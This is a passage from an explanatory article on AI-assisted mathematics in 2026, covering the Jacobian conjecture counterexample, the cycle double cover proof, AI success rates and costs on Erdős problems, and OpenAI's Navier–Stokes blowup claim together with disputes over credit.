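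How the map was found doesn't affect whether it works. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a *formal proof*, written so that a program, Isabelle, can check every step. Other people published checks in a similar program, Lean, on the same day. By November, papers such as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) were treating the counterexample as established.

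### Why the formula works

Written out like this, the cancellation looks like a coincidence. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree up to 18. All 1,329 possible terms besides the constant have to vanish, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

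Tao's explanation, which he published two days after the announcement, starts with factoring. Multiply a linear expression $L$ by a quadratic expression $Q$, both in two variables $s$ and $t$, and the product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, any of which could have been $L$, so three different pairs give the same cubic. (Doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ also leaves the product unchanged, but an extra condition on the pair removes that freedom.)

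If the cubic changes slightly, its factors also change slightly, and as long as $L$ and $Q$ have no common factor, it remains clear which factor came from $L$. Multiplication therefore sends nearby pairs to different cubics but some distant pairs to the same cubic, as a counterexample must.

The conjecture concerns maps from ordinary space, however, and the pairs form a curved set with too many dimensions. Tao fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which cuts the set down to three dimensions, and shows that polynomial changes of variable turn it into ordinary three-dimensional space. He calls this step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In Alpöge's formula, the point $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ stands for the cubic

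$$s^2t - \tfrac14 t^3 = t\left(s - \tfrac12 t\right)\left(s + \tfrac12 t\right),$$

and the three points that land there correspond to the three choices of $L$.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. A *cycle* is a loop that visits no point twice, and a *bridge* is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. No cycle can include a bridge, because a loop that crossed it couldn't get back. The cycle double cover conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

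Take four points, each joined to the other three, and give every edge two of the colours A, B and C.

| Edges | Colours |
|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | A and B |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | A and C |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | B and C |

The edges coloured A form the loop 1–2–4–3–1, those coloured B form 1–2–3–4–1, and those coloured C form 1–3–2–4–1. Each edge has two colours, so it lies on exactly two loops. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, uses this idea to restate the whole problem as giving every edge two colours so that each colour appears an even number of times at every point.

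News reports usually called the conjecture 50 years old, because several mathematicians stated it in the 1970s. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old. People had proved the conjecture for many kinds of graphs, including all those that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The borders of the regions in such a drawing give the double cover.

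OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* only needs to deal with graphs in which three edges meet at every point, because mathematicians already knew that the other cases follow. It uses a theorem that François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick proved independently in the 1970s. They showed that each edge of any such graph without bridges can be given a three-digit binary code other than 000 so that the codes at each point add up to 000. Codes add digit by digit, with $1 + 1 = 0$, so 011, 101 and 110 would be a valid set at a point.

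The eight codes, now including 000, also serve as colours. The aim is to give each edge two colours that add up to its label. At a single point this is easy. If the labels there are $x$, $y$ and $x + y$, pick any colour $t$ and use the pairs

$$\{t,\ t+x\}, \qquad \{t+x,\ t+x+y\}, \qquad \{t,\ t+x+y\}.$$

Each colour occurs either twice or not at all. But the pair chosen at one end of an edge must match the pair chosen at the other, so the values of $t$ must be consistent across the whole graph.

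These requirements form a system of linear equations in zeros and ones. If the system had no solution, some of the equations would add up to $0 = 1$. The proof shows that this can't happen. Whenever the left-hand sides of some equations add up to 0, the sum of the right-hand sides counts certain edges once from each end. The total is therefore even, which means 0 in this arithmetic, so a solution always exists and eight colours are always enough.

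### How OpenAI's model found the proof

OpenAI credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but people wrote the elaborate prompt, which the company released as *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. They told the model to assume that a proof existed, although nobody knew then whether one did, and to run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel.

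The copies had to start with very different approaches. Most were not to be told which approach looked best, so that they wouldn't all follow it to the same dead end. Others had to try to refute each proposed proof, using a list of likely mistakes such as relying on a statement equivalent to the conjecture. The model could look up standard theorems but not search for a solution, and it had to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. It took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

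Much of this was meant to get the model to attempt the problem. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* explains that language models often avoid open problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. The list of mistakes also gave the model knowledge from people familiar with the problem, so "entirely" is accurate for the argument itself but not for the whole effort.

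Noga Alon told Scientific American that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short. Thomas Bloom called it "a very nice proof" that somebody could have found in the 1980s. He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. He suspects the model had read the 1983 paper and relied on it.

Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, states that the proof is correct and lists several independent formal proofs in Lean, including one he helped to write. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, rewrote the argument so that advanced undergraduates could learn it. One consequence he notes is that a graph with $n$ points, three edges at each and at most one edge between any two, has a double cover with at most $n/2$ cycles if it stays connected when any one point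 is removed. The four-point graph above is the only exception. Researchers had already proved this assuming that such a graph has a double cover. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) studies how many different double covers a graph has.

### Why nobody had found them

The Jacobian conjecture was hard for people partly because there are so many possible maps. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week, says that checking so many polynomials is hard for people but not for machines. Still, no machine could check them all. Even if each of the 360 coefficients had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be $3^{360}$, or about $6 \times 10^{171}$, maps to try, and they wouldn't include Alpöge's map, which has coefficients as large as 12.

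The right guess about structure can make a search far smaller. In Alpöge's map, multiplying $x$ by some number $\lambda$ while dividing $y$ by $\lambda$ and $z$ by $\lambda^2$ only rescales the three outputs. Keeping only the terms that fit this pattern leaves 26 coefficients to choose instead of 360.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes another way to narrow the search. No component of an invertible polynomial map can be factored, so a polynomial map with a constant determinant and a factorable component is a counterexample. The third component of Alpöge's map factors as $x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$. Both shortcuts are much easier to see now that the answer is known, and there is no public evidence that Fable used either.

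People may also have searched too little because they expected the conjecture to be true. New Scientist, as quoted by Human Progress, says academics spent decades trying to prove it. Still, there had been warnings that it might be false. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that Sergey Pinchuk had already found a map of the ordinary plane that merges points even though its determinant is never zero. The conjecture survived because that determinant isn't constant. In 2017 a commenter on a mathematics forum wrote that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could simply write down a counterexample.

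Mathematicians did check some cases, but partly in the wrong place. T. T. Moh verified the Jacobian conjecture for two variables up to degree 100, but the counterexample has three variables and a degree of only 7.

The usual belief about the cycle double cover conjecture was correct and people were looking for a proof, so belief in the conjecture can't explain why the problem stayed open. Bloom suspects the obstacle was one small, counterintuitive step. He imagines a mathematician trying the most natural labelling, seeing the linear algebra fail and concluding that the problem couldn't be that easy. An AI system would go on to try small variations.

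Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The Jacobian conjecture's history gave people good reason to avoid it. In 2004 one mathematician spent about a hundred hours checking a proposed proof of the two-variable case and declared it correct, but the proof had a flaw. A person can spend years on such a problem without solving it, but if 64 copies of a model fail after an hour, their developer loses little more than computing time.

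### Finding answers and building theories

Blumberg told Mashable that the Jacobian result was the kind of thing he would expect AI to do, and that a single counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". Mathew complained more mildly to Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

Blumberg's verdict seems too harsh. The formula led Tao and others to an explanation that connects the conjecture to factoring cubics, and it also prompted papers on further counterexamples. But Mathew's complaint is fair about the formula as posted, since the explanation came later and mostly from people, with AI helping to check calculations.

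The cycle double cover proof shows the difference between an answer and a theory more clearly. It takes only two pages because Tutte had developed a theory of labellings like these by the 1950s, and Jaeger and Kilpatrick had later proved that the labelling the proof needs always exists. The model combined these tools in a way that people had missed, but it didn't introduce a concept that other mathematicians might still be using in 70 years. Asking for such a concept would also be harder, because nobody can specify a useful new concept in advance as precisely as OpenAI could tell its model what would count as a complete proof.

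Bloom expects AI systems to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory, patience and belief. He thinks such conjectures are probably a small proportion of open problems, that nobody knows in advance which they are, and that companies report only their successes. The new double cover proof shows that eight colours are always enough, but mathematicians conjecture that five are. That conjecture and the two-variable Jacobian conjecture are still open, and either might need a new theory or just another small twist on existing theory.

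## The Erdős problems: how often AI succeeds across a whole list

The companies behind the mathematical results of 2026 have rarely said how many other problems their models tried and failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can calculate a *success rate*, the share of attempted problems that a model solves. The best place to look for one is the large collection of problems left by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed the unit distance problem.

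Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof, began cataloguing these problems on a public website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems by September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026) describes the problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory.

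### What "open" means

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao says that the problems on the site vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study. If an AI system solves one of these after 50 years, it most likely stayed open because nobody had really tried to solve it.

Other problems on the site turned out to have published answers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Indian Express, Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that contained the answers. Weil later deleted the post.

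Finding those papers was still useful, because researchers can't build on an answer they don't know about. A model trained on a wide range of literature can help when knowledge is split between fields. But finding an existing answer isn't evidence that the model can solve a problem nobody has solved. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI had helped with around 100 Erdős problems, at first through literature search, and had constructed an original, valid proof in at least two cases.

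### Early success rates

The first success rates were 1 to 2%, and the successes were mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. These January 2026 figures come from Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of failed and successful attempts, mostly by GPT-5.2 Pro.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a larger exercise in which AI screened 700 problems labelled open on Bloom's site and experts evaluated the output. The exercise settled the status of 13 problems, or 1.9%. Some of the 13 were answers found in the literature, and nobody had checked separately that all 700 problems were open, so the 1.9% isn't a rate of new proofs.

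In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the system attempted all 353 Erdős statements that people had by then written in Lean, so it solved 2.5% of them. The nine statements came from seven problems, because some were separate parts or variants of the same problem. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

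The answer to one of the others depended on what Erdős meant by "density". AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement matches the question Erdős asked.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, Astra. They included solutions to three more Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many.

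The number of attempts greatly affects the cost per solution. Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to claim that each solution cost less than $2,000. If every attempt cost $2,000, ten solutions would cost $4,000 each if they took 20 attempts in total, and $200,000 each if they took 1,000.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, published in September 2026, avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems and the budget beforehand. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he thought were the most difficult and interesting, covering 65 of the open problems on his site. Each had to be hard enough that a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

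Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Problem 126, one of the two that Astra solved, is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums of pairs from a set of $n$ different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. For a million numbers, $\log n$ is about 14 and $\sqrt n$ is 1,000, although both bounds also involve a constant factor.

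Epoch then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and different settings. It solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can $n$ numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if every finite part almost needs only two? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
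| 126 | How many primes divide the sums of pairs? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible when a graph must avoid a given pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and every attempt failed. So the results weren't mostly luck. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time and never solved most of the others, though a few were close enough to the limit of its ability that another attempt could help.

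People can follow at least some of these solutions. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. It concerns trees, which are connected graphs with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points, as long as $n \ge k$. When $k=3$, the only tree is a chain of two edges. Ten points can have five edges that share no points, but a sixth edge has to share a point with another, which creates the chain.

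Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the points in some order, and count how many later points are joined to the first one. Added up over all possible orders, a graph with $m$ edges gives a total of $2m(n-1)!$. An argument that builds up the tree step by step shows that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, this total is at most $(k-2)n!$. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)n!, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

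A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects that mathematicians will need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

### Newer counts

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch counts solutions from anyone, so this isn't the success rate of any one system. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October.

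That release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of the roughly 4,000. For another 27% of the 372, it claims to have solved only special cases. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, which overstates the success rate because it includes problems that OpenAI doesn't claim to have fully solved.

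Even the 6% figure is provisional, because by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and only 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

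### What a solution costs

Astra's two successful attempts in the main test cost $218 and $247, but someone trying the whole list also has to pay for the failures. The expected cost of a solution is

$$\frac{\text{average cost of an attempt}}{\text{success rate}} \approx \frac{\$300}{0.03} = \$10{,}000.$$

This figure assumes that Epoch enforced the $300 limit at Astra's real prices. OpenAI hadn't published those prices yet, so Epoch used a cheaper model's prices during the test, and each failed attempt actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch corrected the score afterwards by excluding a $405 solution to problem 1. If we count that solution and the actual spending, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or about $12,000 each. The five solutions across all attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

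Easier problems cost much less to solve. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, mostly of uncertain importance, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The table compares the cost per solution, including the cost of failed attempts.

| Problems | System | Share solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 492 sequence conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | under $170 |
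| 492 sequence conjectures | GPT-5.5 | 26% | under $200 |
| About 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI | Unreleased OpenAI model | about 6% | roughly $1,700 to $17,000 |
| Bloom's 68, one attempt each | GPT-6 Astra | 3% | about $10,000 |
| Bloom's 68, all attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 7% | over $44,000 |

The OpenAI range is the least reliable because it is based on Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 for each published result, and on the assumption that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. A few of the results took far more computing than the rest.

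Some published cost comparisons deliberately leave out most failures. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, compares the cost of success on five problems that all three of its systems had solved. This is a fair way to compare the systems' efficiency, but it would greatly understate the expected cost of solving a problem chosen in advance.

### Does AI find the same problems hard?

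Comparing the lists suggests that it largely does. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the sequence conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems, even with six times the budget per problem. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a smaller set of 100 sequence conjectures with a limit of $200, but also none of Bloom's.

Part of this difference may arise because every proof had to be written in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof used. If important problems more often need advanced theory, a model could find the right argument and still use up its budget before formalising it.

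According to Bloom, many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website drew attention to them, and their solutions were simple modifications of familiar techniques. Tao has noticed that solutions tend to be simpler when AI does more of the work. He attributes this partly to selection, because people can run an automated system on hundreds of neglected problems and keep the few it solves.

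One striking exception is the unit distance problem, which Bloom included in a published list of his ten favourite Erdős problems only a month before OpenAI's model solved it, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Another is problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved in about 80 minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes Tao as saying that the solution revealed a new connection between the structure of whole numbers and random processes. One mathematician said that people had overlooked the crucial step despite years of work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the same method settles several other conjectures, so the method also counts as a new research route.

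Problem 1 was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest of $n$ such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. It failed at dozens of newer problems, so a problem's age is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, although age is also a poor guide to how hard it is for people.

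The argument about stalled problems depends on the correlation between how hard problems are for humans and how hard they are for AI being well below 1. METR's 2025 figure of about 0.89 came from software tasks that people could finish. Open problems are mostly ones that few people tried or that were too hard for those who did. A correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow group than across all problems.

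In the bell-curve model from the first section, if the correlation between human and AI difficulty is 0.89 across all problems, it drops to about 0.55 among the 2.3% that people find hardest, because those problems differ much less in human difficulty than problems in general do. The results on the Erdős list are consistent with a moderate correlation like this, though nobody has measured it. AI is still less likely to solve problems that people find harder, but a model could solve a famous old problem and fail at one that experts consider more approachable.

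A positive correlation is also compatible with AI solving the harder problems later. Four of the five models Epoch tested solved none of Bloom's conjectures, but within two months a quarter of the list had solutions.

### Why these problems fell first, and other mathematics

One explanation is that people have given AI systems more chances at Erdős problems. The problems are public, numerous and easy to state, and many already have versions in Lean. Epoch says people recognised them early in 2025 as a possible test for AI, and that attempts had grown dramatically by the end of that year. Neglected problems in other fields may be just as easy for AI, but nobody has catalogued them.

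Bloom also mentions the breadth and patience that helped with the unit distance problem. He told The Indian Express that modern mathematicians tend to have "depth rather than breadth". Adamczewski and Bloom caution that when a solution combines existing methods, experts can take a long time to decide whether it contains a significant new idea.

AI has also solved problems beyond Erdős's. OpenAI's October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% of them are counterexamples. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems tried ten unpublished problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research. Expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the problems. However, the problems had short proofs, and the mathematicians already knew that each could be solved.

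AI is also becoming part of ordinary mathematical research. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures include only what researchers chose to disclose, so they don't measure how often researchers tried AI and found it didn't help.

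People supplied the main question in all these tests, but a model may have to find its own lemmas, the smaller results that a larger proof depends on. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that, in his research, finding the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

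## The Navier–Stokes claim: credit and checking

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an answer to a far more famous question than any on Erdős's list. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, has offered $1 million each since 2000. The answer is much harder to check than the short answers to the Jacobian and cycle double cover conjectures, which mathematicians could check quickly. It is also harder to decide who deserves credit, because AI systems built on an unusual approach that two mathematicians had spent years developing.

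### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as the flow carries it along.

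If the flow starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks in the velocity at any scale, does it stay smooth forever, or can the speed become infinite somewhere within a finite time? Mathematicians call the second possibility a *blowup* or *singularity*. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist if we allow rough ones, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether solutions that start smooth stay smooth.

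Mathematicians solved the two-dimensional version of the problem decades ago. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that in three dimensions, the main quantity they can control is the fluid's total energy, and controlling it doesn't rule out ever smaller and faster whirls. The lecture notes *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) trace this idea back to Leonardo da Vinci's description of large eddies feeding smaller ones.

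A rough calculation shows why energy is too weak a limit. Suppose each whirl passes its motion to one half as wide and twice as fast. The new whirl has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it needs only half as much energy. It also turns in a quarter of the time, because the fluid travels half as far at twice the speed.

| Step | Width | Speed | Energy | Duration |
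|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | about 1/1,000,000 |

The durations add up to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$, so infinitely many steps would finish in a finite time. Viscosity doesn't obviously prevent this, because its strength relative to the flow depends on width times speed, which stays the same at every step. In two dimensions, each new whirl would need as much energy as the last, while viscosity kept using some up. The calculation shows only that energy doesn't rule out a blowup in three dimensions. The motion might still scatter into many weak whirls instead of staying in one.

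Clay's official statement, by the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four versions of the problem, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B say that smooth flows last forever without an outside force. Versions C and D say that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could therefore both be true, so someone could solve the prize problem by proving C and still leave open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

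### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its construction, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

It is easy to make a fluid blow up if any force is allowed. You can choose an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at some time $T$, put it into the equations and solve for the force $f$. But $f$ usually becomes infinite too. For example, if the speed grows like $1/(T-t)$, the acceleration grows like $1/(T-t)^2$, and the force must balance it unless the other terms do. In OpenAI's construction, the acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

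OpenAI began the project on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave groups of AI agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, and assigned different groups to prove and disprove smoothness. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and produced a blowup, with no outside force, for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful findings between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

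Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would add up to about 100 years of continuous work, though the number running at once probably varied. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. People supplied the problem and decided where to concentrate the agents, but few research groups could have tried so many approaches in four days.

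The result has no immediate practical use. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules. A whirl in water that started 1 cm wide would be about the size of one molecule after halving in width 25 times, and the equations would stop applying long before that.

### Who found the approach?

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a singularity in the Euler equations for fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spun in opposite directions. They proved that the singularity forms by accounting for every possible numerical error, and similar methods came to dominate the field. But the cylinder has a wall, which can help a singularity form, and the prize problem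 has no walls.

In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, developed a method that didn't use a computer. It combines infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each smooth by itself, into a flow with a singularity. He calls this an "infinite cascade". By 2023 he and Córdoba had used the method on a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules don't allow.

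According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the problem because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup could happen. They may have overlooked a promising approach because of that assumption, as mathematicians overlooked the unit distance counterexample because they believed Erdős's conjecture. In this case, though, people noticed the approach before AI did.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample, took up the approach with help from Claude, Codex and other tools. In mid-August, after months of slow progress, they obtained blowups with smooth forces for the Euler equations and a related system. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that they reported another result, for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but withheld it because they hadn't finished verifying it. They published the other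 results the day before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex and asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from them. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work, but at first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company later investigated Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months and concluded they could not have influenced the system. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether his data played a part. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account to rely on, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these tools on unpublished work.

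Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve much of the credit even if no private draft reached the model. Their papers were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on the pair's work. Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Martínez-Zoroa said "It would have been nice to do this ourselves" and that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

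Mathematicians had other complaints about credit. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures that criticised OpenAI for announcing the result without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. Scientific American reported a similar complaint about two of the company's August results.

### Finishing a route or opening one

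The remaining step was to build an infinite cascade whose total force stayed smooth. This was hard, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed it. But they had chosen the direction, and two AI-assisted efforts obtained blowups with smooth forces within about three weeks of each other, which suggests that the earlier work had made the step feasible. OpenAI's Euler result may be a better candidate for a new approach because it uses no force, but experts would first have to establish how much of its argument comes from the earlier method.

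OpenAI's work on another Millennium problem shows how much existing groundwork can matter. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

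The same question about credit arose in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already found a promising subject and gathered evidence about it, even if Claude supplied an important step. The main published ideas in the Navier–Stokes case are easy to identify, but to judge credit for the enzyme system, an outsider would need to see what the group gave Claude and what Claude replied.

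With a record of the prompts, files and papers that a system used, experts could check whether the decisive idea was already in them. A stricter test would be to train a model only on texts from before Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation, give it the Navier–Stokes problem, and see whether it proposed anything like his cascade. Later use is also good evidence. If mathematicians take something that first appeared in the AI's proof and use it where the older method had failed, the AI has contributed a new approach, as OpenAI's model did with number fields of growing degree. This is true even if the AI started from other people's ideas.

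### What a formal proof guarantees

A proof that passes Lean's check is extremely unlikely to contain a logical gap. But as with the Erdős problem about density, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant.

A small mistake in the statement can make a famous problem trivial. Clay requires the force in version C to be smooth for all time. If the statement required it to be smooth only before the blowup, the easy method of choosing a flow and solving for the force would be enough, and Lean would accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions are also dangerous, because any conclusion follows from them.

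Experts can check a statement much faster than they can read a long proof. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced its 17 million lines of Lean code with Claude. The next day, two organisations that support Lean certified both the statement and the proof, although nobody had read the whole proof. The Yang–Mills statement took longer to check. Five physicists spent about two weeks on the claim before they were satisfied that the Lean version matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, which is written in ordinary mathematical language.

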